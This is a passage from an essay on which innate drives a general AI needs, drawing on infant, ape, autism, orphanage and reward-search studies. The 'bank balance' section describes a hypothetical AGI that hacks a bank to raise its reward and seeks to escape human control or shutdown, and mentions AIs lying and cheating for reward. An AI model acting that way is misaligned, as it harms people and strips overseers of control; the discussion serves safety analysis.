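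The figure of 49,866 is the average for both recorded groups together. These babies heard about 50% more Mandarin than the first group but did no better than babies who had heard none, so hearing the sounds wasn't enough. Babies may learn more from a live person because they pay more attention, as the attention scores suggest. But those scores measured where the babies looked, so the sound-only group, which had nothing to watch, was likely to score low. The video group also paid more attention than the sound-only group without learning any more. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that a live speaker looks at the book or toy she is naming. The baby can follow her gaze, which may help in picking out words. In *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, Kuhl asks whether the social brain controls which speech a baby learns from.

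Recordings do sometimes work. Babies can learn patterns in a small set of artificial syllables from sound alone. Some young songbirds learn a recorded song if they can play it to themselves by pressing a key, which suggests that control over the sound matters, as Cannell might expect. Kuhl and other colleagues later let babies start Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Brain measurements showed more learning in babies who did this with another baby than in those who did it alone. The other baby knew no Mandarin, so her presence presumably made the videos more exciting rather than more informative.

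The experiment supports Byrnes's view that learning language from raw experience requires more than curiosity and exposure to speech. It doesn't support the claim that sympathy or pride is also necessary, since a baby can find a person interesting without caring about her. The experiment also concerns only nine-month-old humans, whereas language models have learned Mandarin from text without social interaction, though from far more language than any child hears.

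### The case that social drives are essential

A stronger claim is that a learner has to want to share things with other people, and not just notice them. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares children with apes, has made the best-known case for it. He and his colleagues argued in 2005 that what distinguishes people is shared intentionality, the ability to take part with others in activities with a joint goal, together with the motivation to do so. The argument runs roughly as follows:

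1. No one could invent language, mathematics or engineering alone, so an intelligent adult has learned most of what she knows from other people.
2. Learning from others in this way depends on attending to things together, cooperating and being taught.
3. Children do these things because they want to share experiences and goals with others, and not only because doing so gets them what they want.
4. Without that wish, a learner would miss most of human culture and end up closer to an ape in what it could do.

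Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and their colleagues tested a related idea in 2007. They gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and cause, such as finding hidden food, the children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On tasks about learning from others, communicating and understanding intentions, the children got 74% right, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Critics objected that the children, unlike the apes, were tested by a member of their own species and had a parent close by.

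Those tasks measured skills, but another experiment came closer to measuring motivation. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had toddlers and young chimpanzees play games with an adult who suddenly stopped. The toddlers tried to get the adult to start again, sometimes in games with no prize, while the chimpanzees never did. The toddlers seemed to want to play together, which fits with babies pointing things out to adults just to share them. Carruthers draws on a wider range of evidence to reach the related conclusion that human nature is best thought of as whatever makes culture possible, including innate biases about whom to learn from and ways of quickly picking up a group's values.

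Step 3 is the weak point for anyone designing a machine. Tomasello may be right about why children cooperate, but another kind of learner could cooperate for other reasons. Byrnes gives two reasons why one person might imitate another. If you want an apple and see someone take one out of a cabinet, you will look in the cabinet too. If the popular children at school start skateboarding, you may want to skateboard because you admire them. Only the second reason requires a social drive. A machine that wants better solar cells has the first kind of reason to read papers, ask questions and work with a team.

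A machine that learned from people only for the first reason might miss some knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, then leave it for days before cooking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and a cook who skipped the other steps would feel fine for years before the poison harmed her. Someone who copied only the steps she understood would have poisoned her family, while people who copy their elders out of respect are safe without knowing why. But a machine could learn from a few such cases that old recipes often contain steps worth keeping, and follow them for that reason. This would be harder at the start, before it knew of any such cases.

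### Autism and social motivation

If weak social drives held back general learning, the effect might be visible in autism. The social-motivation theory, which Coralie Chevallier and her colleagues set out in 2012, holds that autistic children find people less rewarding. On their account, the children look at people less, get less practice with them and so fall behind in understanding them. Difficulty in working out what others think is then a result of low motivation, not its cause. *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* proposes a similar path from an innate preference for faces to later social behaviour, though it describes the link as speculation.

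Jaswal and Akhtar object that people mistake unusual behaviour for a lack of interest, and there are two further problems. First, Warren Jones and Ami Klin tracked where babies looked as they watched videos of a woman talking to them. At two months, babies later diagnosed with autism looked at her eyes about as much as other babies did, and the difference appeared over the following months. So whatever first draws a baby's attention to faces seems to work normally in them. Second, when Caitlin Clements and her colleagues combined brain-imaging studies in 2018, they found that autistic people's responses to rewards differed for money and objects as well as faces, so the problem doesn't look specifically social.

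If the theory is right that autistic people have much weaker social motivation than usual, then the many who talk, read and do science show that general intelligence can develop despite it. Autistic people who have an intellectual disability don't show that weak social motivation impairs intelligence, since the same genes could cause both the disability and the autism. If the theory is wrong and autistic people have ordinary social drives, their abilities aren't evidence about whether intelligence can develop without those drives. Neither result supports the claim that social drives are essential.

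Some autistic children have learned a language mostly from screens. Mikhail Kissine and his colleagues described autistic children in Tunisia who spoke Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of cartoons and news programmes, although their families spoke Tunisian Arabic at home. No one around them used the formal language in conversation, so television was the likely source. These are only a few children, and they may also have enjoyed company. Still, their cases suggest that some children can learn a language without the live partner that Kuhl's babies seemed to need.

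### Children raised in institutions

Disturbing evidence about social life and intelligence comes from Romania. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, tens of thousands of Romanian children were living in state institutions, where a few staff looked after many babies and rarely talked or played with them. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2000. They chose 136 children aged between 6 and 31 months from six institutions and assigned half of them at random to foster families, while the other half continued with the usual care. Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers recruited and paid the families themselves. For comparison, they followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

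| Group | Developmental score at 42 months | IQ at 54 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual institutional care | 77 | 73 |
| Foster care | 86 | 81 |
| Never in an institution | 103 | 109 |

Because the researchers assigned children to foster families at random, the gap of about eight points between the first two groups is good evidence that the families made the difference. Timing also mattered. Children who entered foster care before 18 months scored an average of 94 at 42 months, compared with 80 for those who entered after 30 months. At age 18, the foster-care group was still about nine IQ points ahead of the group in usual care. The larger gap between both groups and the family-raised children is harder to interpret, because children didn't end up in institutions at random.

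The evidence from the institutions does not show that intelligence requires social drives. The institutions deprived children of other people's attention, but nothing suggests that they removed the children's wish for it. A drive can persist when it is not satisfied, as hunger does when there is no food. Many of the children would approach a stranger eagerly, or even leave with one, which would not be expected of a child without social drives.

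To test whether a social drive is essential, researchers would have to vary the drive while keeping the amount of company a child gets constant. They would need babies who had attentive parents but no wish for company, approval or affection. People with psychopathy come closest to this, but they are still interested in other people, so studying them can't show whether a learner could do without that interest.

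The Romanian study can't separate the effect of social contact from the effects of everything that comes with it either. Foster parents provided affection, but also conversation, toys, outings and someone to notice illness. Any of these could have raised the scores. The study does make it plausible that social drives help indirectly. If children need so much from adults, a baby who never smiled or reached out might get less of what it needs, and so learn less. A developer can avoid this problem by giving a machine as much conversation as it needs, even if it has no social drives.

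### Borrowed culture

One could object that the sociopath is generally intelligent only because other people's social drives made up for what his lacked. His language and science came from people who taught their children, shared their results and trusted strangers enough to work with them. On this view, sympathy is essential to the group, though not to each member.

The obvious reply is that an AGI could borrow culture in the same way, since the language and science already exist and a machine doesn't need sympathy to learn them. Cannell, who disagrees with Byrnes about much else, also expects the first AGIs to absorb human culture instead of reinventing it. This reply is enough for a developer who wants one machine to design solar cells.

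A society made up only of agents that don't care about company, with no human culture to start from, is a separate case. Deaf children in Nicaragua show how much a group can create for itself. When schools for them opened in Managua in the late 1970s, the children arrived with only the gestures they used at home. Together they developed a new sign language, and younger children made its grammar more complex. But these children wanted to talk to one another, and nobody knows whether a group that didn't care about company would have done the same.

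Self-interest could support some of the cooperation that culture needs. As an invented example, suppose that explaining a discovery lowers an agent's utility by 1 and raises the listener's by 3. If two agents trade discoveries, each gains 2 per round. An agent that takes without giving gains 3 once and then nothing, because its partner stops sharing. If the chance of another round is always p, trading yields an expected total of 2/(1 − p), which is more than 3 whenever p is above one third. So two selfish agents that expect to keep meeting have good reason to share.

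The same calculation gives no reason to write for readers who will never repay the writer. Someone who explains a discovery to people not yet born loses 1 and gets nothing in return, however large p is, yet much of what people inherit came to them this way. People do it out of pride, affection for children and the wish for a good name. Selfish agents would need another reason, such as payment from those who benefit.

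But agents without sympathy need not be selfish. If they all wanted better solar cells, whoever invented them, each would share its discoveries freely, because a discovery would serve its goal just as well in another agent's hands. A shared nonhuman drive might therefore replace the social drives, at least for sharing knowledge. Agents that each wanted to fill a different bank account would have no such reason to share. They might still build up a culture through trade and contracts, but getting started would be hard because they would need a language before they could agree on a contract. A developer who wants to raise a population of AGIs from nothing therefore can't assume that social drives are inessential.

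## Testing the sort on artificial systems

A programmer can delete the curiosity term from a reward function and retrain the learner from scratch, an experiment nobody can run on a child. She can also delete two drives at once, repeat the run a hundred times and count the failures. This avoids most of the problems with clinical cases. But today's artificial learners either are trained in very simple environments or, like language models, learn in a way that may have little to do with how brains learn.

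### Searching for the best reward function

A designer who deletes human drives one by one will only ever find reward functions that are pieces of the human one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a wider search. Researchers choose a learner and a large set of possible reward functions. They let the learner live out a lifetime in a simulated world with one of these functions and then judge how well it did by a separate measure, called fitness. After trying thousands of functions, they keep the one with the highest average fitness. In a longer account, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

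r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm.
- R is the set of reward functions that the researchers try.
- P is a probability distribution over environments.
- h is the history of one lifetime, in which A learns from reward function r in an environment drawn from P.
- F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime.
- E[F(h)] is the average fitness over many environments and lifetimes.
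- r* is the optimal reward function.

The agent learns only from r and never sees F. In evolution, F is roughly the number of descendants, while r rewards things like food and sex. For an AGI, F might be the number of working solar cells it designs. F has to be separate from r, because an agent scored by its own reward would get a perfect score for doing nothing if r rewarded that. Gershman similarly points out that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long.

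The set R always includes a function that gives fitness as the reward, so the best function in R can't do worse than that one. The interesting cases are those where it does much better.

In one experiment, an agent lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine cells, arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the agent can't see it from any other cell. Whenever the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at random at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The reward has two terms:

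reward = a × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action it last took two steps ago earns 0.5b, and one it last took 50 steps ago earns 0.98b, so the second term is a simple reward for novelty.

| Reward function | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on novelty (b) | Worms eaten, on average |
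| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent whose only drive was food ate about one worm in its whole life and did far worse than an agent with no drives. It plans using a world model that it learns while acting, and the model bases its predictions only on the current observation. After a meal, the model predicts food where the agent has eaten before, so the agent gets stuck. Adding the novelty reward doesn't fix the model, but it keeps the agent trying corridors it hasn't visited lately.

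To sort a drive, we should compare the best reward function that includes it with the best one that leaves it out. Of the two functions without novelty, the one with no reward at all does better. Removing novelty therefore reduces this agent's total from 409 worms to about 61, a drop of 85%. By most standards, that makes the drive essential in practice.

This agent needs the reward for novelty, but one that remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal could find worms by planning instead. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. A designer therefore can't sort the drives once and apply the result to every learner, because improving the learning algorithm may make a drive unnecessary.

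### Helpful drives and essential ones

In one experiment in the 2009 paper, a search for the best reward function produced one that penalised thirst. Food was always available in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and −0.05 when it was also thirsty. Every function that beat the best eating-only reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

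That search looks for the best reward function rather than the smallest one that works, so the result can include a drive that helps only a little. A designer who treated every drive in that function as essential would keep too many. The narrow range also makes it risky to copy a human drive without knowing how strong it should be.

Another simulated world contained two boxes. Closed boxes held food, and after opening one the agent had to eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in any other situation (−0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life playing with boxes, and when food finally appeared it already knew how to get it.

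An agent in the same world could also explore without any reward for boxes. The best reward function that depended only on eating gave a small negative reward whenever the agent was hungry. The agent's initial estimates for untried actions were close to zero, which was better than the reward it was getting, so it tried everything. An agent that received exactly zero reward when hungry did much worse. Mild, constant dissatisfaction led the agent to explore, as curiosity would, so the two are a small example of drives that can partly replace each other.

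These results depend on the environments. If food lay in the open, there would be no reason to reward opening boxes. None of these worlds contains another agent, so a social drive could not have appeared among the best rewards, however useful it is to people. The researchers also choose the candidate rewards in R, and a search over rewards for eating and novelty can't find a drive to listen to speech.

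Which rewards help also depends on how long the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for eating would learn the best behaviour given enough time in an unchanging world, if its learning algorithm and view of the world were good enough. Rewarding play helps because the agent's life is too short for that. When food was available throughout a 10,000-step life, the best reward function gave a half-open box +0.1 or +0.2 instead of −0.01, although the boxes worked in the same way.

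Nobody could run this search on an AGI. Testing 54,000 functions in 200 worlds each takes 10.8 million lifetimes. That is feasible on a grid of 36 cells, but not when each lifetime is a very expensive training run. For systems with anything like human abilities, we can study only the few that developers have already built.

### Language models as a dissociation case

After learning to predict human text, a large language model gets rewards for correct answers and for answers that people or other models rate highly. Nothing in this process corresponds to hunger or pain, and the standard methods include no reward for curiosity, though companies don't publish all their training methods.

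The resulting systems are very capable. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives a figure of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Research is a harder test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both papers the agents produced.

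Whether such a system is generally intelligent depends on the definition, but it is capable enough to be worth studying as we would study a patient who lacks a drive. There are three ways to interpret it.

The drives that language models lack may be inessential to general intelligence. This is convincing for hunger and pain, and it agrees with the evidence from people who have never felt pain. The argument is weaker for social drives, because training on human ratings works somewhat like a reward for approval. Models also learn from text written by people with the usual social drives, so a model that imitates them will often act as though it had those drives too.

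Another possibility is that human text supplied what the missing drives would have provided. People wrote about bridges, diseases and one another because those things interested them, and they wrote very little about the shapes of particular clouds. A model trained on their writing doesn't need a drive to attend to people, because the writers already chose what to attend to. It can learn that stoves burn from people who were burned. On this interpretation, a language model resembles the woman who can't feel pain but has careful parents, and it shows that a learner can manage without curiosity if it learns from the writing of millions of curious people.

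We can't tell from benchmark scores which of these explanations is right. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that such scores reflect both a system's capacity to learn and its exposure to relevant material. A model that does well on a test may be good at working things out, or its training data may have included something similar. They also claim that two systems with identical experience but different built-in directives would organise their knowledge differently. If so, a model could reproduce everything that curious people wrote down and still be worse than they were at making new discoveries. They propose this but report no system that tests it.

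Byrnes thinks language models are too different from brain-like AGI for us to learn anything about it from them. When a reader asked whether the helpfulness of current models was evidence about how future AGIs would behave, he called it irrelevant for this reason. One important difference is that a language model can write what it predicts a mathematician would write next without any further motivation. A brain-like learner that makes the same prediction still needs a reason to do mathematics itself, and that reason has to come from its reward function.

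Byrnes seems right that we can't infer the needs of a brain-like learner from a language model. But language models refute the broader claim that nothing could do advanced mathematics without hunger, pain or a body to protect. His position is also compatible with the idea that human text took the place of curiosity in these models. If it did, a brain-like learner that started from nothing would need another source for what the text provided.

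### Starting from a trained model

The reader of Byrnes's post who suggested adding rewards to a trained language model wasn't sure that the result would still count as brain-like. But it would start with some ability to tell what is worth exploring. In the earlier example of 20 correct moves in a row, an agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If a trained model has learned enough from text about similar problems to pick the right move 80% of the time, it will succeed about once in 87 attempts (0.8²⁰), and ordinary reinforcement learning can use those successes to improve it.

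The benefit depends on whether the text covers every step. If the model gives the right move only a 1% chance at one of the 20 steps, it succeeds about once in 6,900 attempts, and with a few more such steps it would again almost never reach the reward. These are the steps nobody has written down, and a machine meant to make discoveries will meet many of them. Starting from a trained model should therefore remove the need for curiosity about things people already understand, but may not remove it for things nobody understands yet. By the time the system reaches those, though, it might have learned that exploring is useful, as Byrnes expects of a mature AGI.

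### Exploration bonuses in language models

Researchers have tested whether a trained model still benefits from a curiosity reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains why exploration is hard for models that learn to reason. The model usually gets a reward only for its final answer, and one early mistake can ruin a long chain of steps. A model may also settle too soon on one style of answer.

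Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a bonus for answers that the model itself finds surprising:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log(probability the model gave to each word)

total reward = r + w × min(|r|/k, s × B)

T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and r is the ordinary reward for being right or wrong. The number s scales the bonus, k caps it at a fraction of the ordinary reward, and w shrinks during training so the model explores most at the beginning. Without the cap, the model could get a large reward by writing strange nonsense.

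The invented figures below use w = 1, k = 2 and s = 0.5, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Surprise (B) | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and familiar | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Correct and surprising | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong and surprising | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The model gains most from unusual answers that turn out to be right and loses most from confident mistakes. Dai and colleagues also used a version that rewards answers whose value is uncertain, measuring uncertainty by how much several trained estimators disagree. Overall, the method improved scores on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, by about three points, or roughly one more correct answer out of 30.

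Counting how often the model has produced similar answers was less successful, though counting had worked in some Atari games. When Dai and colleagues tried it, most answers fell into the same few categories, so the counts hardly distinguished them. *Count Counts* (2025) developed a more elaborate count-based bonus but had to filter and limit it, because giving a bonus at too many steps made training unstable and encouraged aimless exploration. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) added a curiosity reward because its models learn by comparing their own answers, and they can't learn this way once all the answers are alike.

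The curiosity bonus in *CDE* gave modest help to a model that already knew a lot, and standard training works without it. This fits the idea that curiosity matters most at the start, but competition mathematics is a poor place to look for a large effect because people have written so much about it.

It is also doubtful that these bonuses amount to curiosity. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that *CDE* measures how surprising the model's own words are, not how the world responds to its actions. A person with an equivalent drive would enjoy hearing herself say unexpected things, whether or not she learned anything. If they are right, the three points measure the value of variety and are little evidence about a drive to understand the world.

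A reward for new observations has a different problem, which is that an agent can collect it by watching a noisy screen. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either inspect its world or keep a display running that shows random labels. The agent gets a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation it has already made N times, so a new label earns 1 and one it has seen three times earns 0.5. Inspection produces at most two kinds of informative observation, while the display keeps producing labels the agent has seldom seen. Over 64 steps or more, every strategy that earns the largest possible bonus skips the inspection. If a designer removed this bonus and saw no loss, the result would show that this particular bonus was useless, but curiosity could still be useful.

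### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score when the games came out in March 2026, at 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Opus 5 in July. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% for Astra on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

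Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The lower score is the fair comparison with other models. But both tests used the same model, so better handling of past experience was enough to raise the score by 37 points, with no change to anything that could count as a drive.

A high score shows that a system can explore an unfamiliar world well enough to win, but not why it explores, because systems that explore for different reasons could press the same buttons in the same order. A system might calculate that pressing an unknown button is the best way to find out how to win. It might imitate the many people who have written about figuring out a new game, or it might have learned to explore from rewards in similar games during training. Or its developer might have used a curiosity reward and not said so.

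Amayuelas and colleagues call a system curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions because they should improve the predictions, and keeps the improvement after it can no longer see the original observations. They don't accept behaviour alone as evidence. By this standard, they argue, current agents built on language models explore without being curious, because the network's connections stay fixed while it plays. They acknowledge that a network might do something equivalent internally as it reads its own history, and say that in such cases curiosity hasn't been demonstrated but hasn't been shown to be absent either.

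When sorting drives, why a system explores matters more than what we call the behavior. If Astra explores in order to win, ARC-AGI-3 supports the view that a knowledgeable system can treat exploration as a means to an end. That would be good evidence that such a system no longer needs curiosity, but not that it could have acquired its knowledge without curiosity, because Astra began with an enormous amount of human text.

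### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether language models can do without curiosity or rely on the curiosity of the people who wrote their training text, researchers would need a world that no human text describes. They could simulate an invented chemistry and give an agent the task of producing certain materials. The agent would receive a reward only after a long series of correct steps. Fitness would be the number of materials it could make in new versions of the world after a fixed amount of training.

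The experiment would compare two kinds of learner, a predictor and an actor. The predictor, like a language model, would first learn to continue written records of other agents' experiments and then train on rewards. The actor, which is closer to Byrnes's picture, would learn a model of the world from everything it observed, including any records, but would choose its actions based only on the rewards it expected.

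Each learner would start with no records, with records from agents that had a well-tuned curiosity reward, or with equally long records from agents that acted at random. With no records, the predictor would have only its own attempts to learn from. Half of the learners in each group would also get their own curiosity reward. That makes 12 combinations, and each would need many runs because a single success could be luck. The researchers should also search for the best strength of each reward, as in the optimal-reward framework, because failure at one setting would not show that the drive itself was at fault.

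| Result without a curiosity reward | Best explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Both learners succeed with no records | Curiosity is inessential |
| Both succeed with curious agents' records and fail otherwise | Records can supply what curiosity would have gathered |
| Both do equally well with either kind of record but fail with none | The amount of experience matters, not the curiosity behind it |
| The predictor succeeds with curious agents' records, but the actor fails with the same records | Language models are a poor guide to brain-like AGI, as Byrnes holds |

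The actor must also succeed when it has a curiosity reward. If it fails then too, the task is too hard or the algorithm too weak, and its failure without the reward shows nothing about the drive. Some learners should lose the curiosity reward halfway through training, to test Byrnes's claim that a system needs it only early on. After training, the researchers could change some of the chemical rules so that the old records become misleading. A learner that had only absorbed other agents' discoveries should then do much worse than one that had learned to investigate.

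A small addition to the simulated world would test whether actors need a drive to attend to others. The world could contain a device that runs Rule 110, which offers endless patterns to learn but no useful materials, and a skilled agent that makes materials in plain view. If curious actors spend their lives at the device unless they are also rewarded for watching the skilled agent, Byrnes is right that curiosity needs direction. If they start watching the agent without that reward, Cannell is right that general drives are enough, at least in that world.

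Byrnes could still object that the actor isn't much like a brain and that a made-up chemistry set is far simpler than founding a company. Researchers could partly answer this by repeating the experiment in larger worlds. If the actor's need for curiosity grew with the size of the world, it would be reasonable to expect an AGI that starts from nothing to need it too.

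## Deciding which inessential drives to build in

Once a developer knows which drives an AGI needs in order to learn, she still has to decide which others to add for other people's benefit. An AGI may be able to design solar cells without sympathy, for example, but the people who live with it might need it to have some. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important chance to influence what a brain-like AGI will want.

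### From social drives to ethics

Byrnes's warning that an AGI will lack human kindness by default rests on four premises:

1. An agent behaves ethically for its own sake only if something makes ethical behaviour attractive to it.
2. In people, that attraction comes from the social drives.
3. General intelligence doesn't require the social drives.
4. Developers will build in whatever intelligence requires and whatever makes the machine profitable. They will leave out the rest unless someone works out how to include it and persuades them to.

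If all four are true, a capable AGI will by default have no wish to behave ethically.

People who hope that intelligence brings moral concern reject the first premise. They may think that there are moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act on them. Byrnes takes no position on whether there are moral truths, because his pebble example suggests that a machine could know them and not care. Philosophers known as internalists disagree, because they think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least slightly motivated not to do it. Psychopaths who can say which acts are wrong look like counterexamples, but an internalist can answer that they are only reporting what other people call wrong. That answer wouldn't reassure a developer, because her machine could also report everything people have said about morality without making any moral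 judgement of its own.

Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* on attempts to teach psychopaths empathy. The students got better at faking it, and one teacher concluded that the class had been "a finishing school for them". Byrnes adds that appealing to their interest in staying out of prison seems to work better. The first premise predicts this, since such appeals rely on something the person already wants. This evidence is anecdotal, but *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also concludes from history that exceptional intelligence doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour, and quotes Descartes's remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as the greatest virtues.

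A more modest hope is that an intelligent machine will behave well because cooperation benefits it. It might keep its promises to win allies. Byrnes doesn't count this as ethical motivation, and it wouldn't protect people from a machine that no longer needed allies.

The second premise is plausible for people but doesn't show that every ethical machine needs human social drives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness very early in training, which makes it more likely that these concepts will shape their motives. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch wouldn't have this advantage.

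The studies of psychopathy support the third premise more strongly as a claim that general intelligence doesn't need normal levels of sympathy and guilt than as a claim that it doesn't need them at all. The fourth premise is a prediction about developers, and Byrnes gives a reason to doubt part of it. He finds that the idea of an AGI with human-like social instincts appeals to many people, sometimes even those who want to speed up AI. Some developers may therefore want to include these instincts, but the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the code for them.

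### Hawkins and the cortex without drives

Hawkins devotes a chapter of *A Thousand Brains* to the existential risks of machine intelligence. He distinguishes an "old brain", which supplies the drives, from the neocortex, which learns a model of the world. According to one reader's notes on the book, he argues that a pure thinking machine would have no innate goals and do nothing without instructions.

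Byrnes finds each step of this reasoning reasonable, but no one planned to build a cortex alone. People want AGI to do things, so developers will attach some reward function to the cortex. Hawkins seems to agree that the cortex needs some addition. Another reader's summary of *A Thousand Brains* lists an equivalent of the old brain among the things a useful machine needs, because intelligence alone has no goals.

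Hawkins's research programme raises the same question. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, a system based on the neocortex that learns by moving and sensing, with robotics among its intended uses. The designer of such a system has to choose what determines where it moves next, though this needn't resemble hunger or fear.

When Byrnes posted *My "Thousand Brains" book review* on the forum of Numenta, Hawkins's company, a reader disputed his claim that motivation is an unsolved problem. The reader said that the basal ganglia, which help choose actions, learn from reward and punishment signals, and that these signals are the real source of motivation. This account covers where the signals go, but a developer also needs to know which events should trigger them, and Byrnes considers that part unsolved.

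He also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins identifies "us" with the model of the world in the neocortex and hopes that we will overcome the old brain and aim for a better future. But if the neocortex has no goals, it can't want a better future. Byrnes thinks people make this mistake because they like to credit the cortex with motives they are proud of, such as wanting to understand the universe, and to blame hunger and lust on the brainstem. In his theory, all of these motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem.

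One of Byrnes's readers defended a better version of Hawkins's idea, in which developers build something close to a cortex alone and direct it with text prompts. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a similar proposal to build machines without autonomy or animal-like goals and give them only limited, selfless goals. The survey objects that a machine with clear and selfless goals can still cause harm, and that machines may get around their constraints. Prompts work only on a system that already tends to follow them. Language models get this tendency from their training. A brain-like AGI would have to get it from its reward function, so the developer would still have to decide what to reward.

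### The bank balance

Most developers, Byrnes expects, would make the obvious choice. He imagines kidnapping a random machine-learning researcher from a conference and forcing him to build an AI that increases a bank balance. The researcher's code would almost certainly contain a reward function that mentions the bank balance. In its simplest form, it might be

reward = balance now − balance at the previous step

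Byrnes thinks that such a drive would work for a while. The figures below are invented.

| What the AGI does | Reward | What the company gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells a useful product | 10,000 | $10,000 |
| Borrows $1 million | 1,000,000 | Cash, but an equal debt |
| Hacks the bank and edits the balance | 1,000,000,000 | Nothing it can legally keep |

An inexperienced AGI doesn't know how to get a large loan or break into a bank, so the best it can do is sell things. The company sees its profits rise and concludes that the reward function is good. As the AGI becomes more competent, it can also use the methods in the other two rows, which bring in far more money. The developer could subtract debts from the balance, which would deal with the loan but not the hacking. Punishing the AGI for hacking would require a program that could recognise every form of it, which is much harder to write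 than one that reads a balance.

The AGI would also have a reason to get out of human control, since people might correct the balance or switch the machine off. Byrnes thinks it could plausibly end up with a secret wish to escape and kill everyone. Nobody has observed this, but AI systems have often found unintended ways to collect a reward, and Byrnes cites a list of examples. He doesn't think a kinder-sounding goal would solve the problem, because nobody knows how to write any drive that would reliably keep an AGI under control, including the seemingly ideal drive to do whatever the supervisor wants. He does expect some nonhuman drives would be very good for safety, if anyone could find them.

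### Choosing among the social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has already built a brain-like AGI that lies and cheats to get its reward, and that its makers ask him what reward function they should have written. He would start from the social drives that sometimes make people kind, but he would leave out traits such as teenage angst and bloodlust, which he sees no use for in a machine.

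He focuses on four rewards, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
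| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer and bad when they are happy | Provocation Reward: it feels good to make them angry with you |

Byrnes thinks the two rewards in each row come from the same innate circuit. He illustrates Approval Reward in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* with a conversation in which he and Zoe are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems to feel good, he feels good too, so he comes to want Zoe to like him and what he does. This later grows into pride, because he can imagine how people he admires would see him even when they aren't there.

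His account can be simplified to

reward = f × p

where p is how good the other person seems to feel, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If someone is suffering and p is −1, a person with f = 0.8 gets a reward of −0.8, which is sympathy. A person with f = −0.5 gets +0.5, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes suggests keeping f above zero in an AGI, so that the enemy row never applies.

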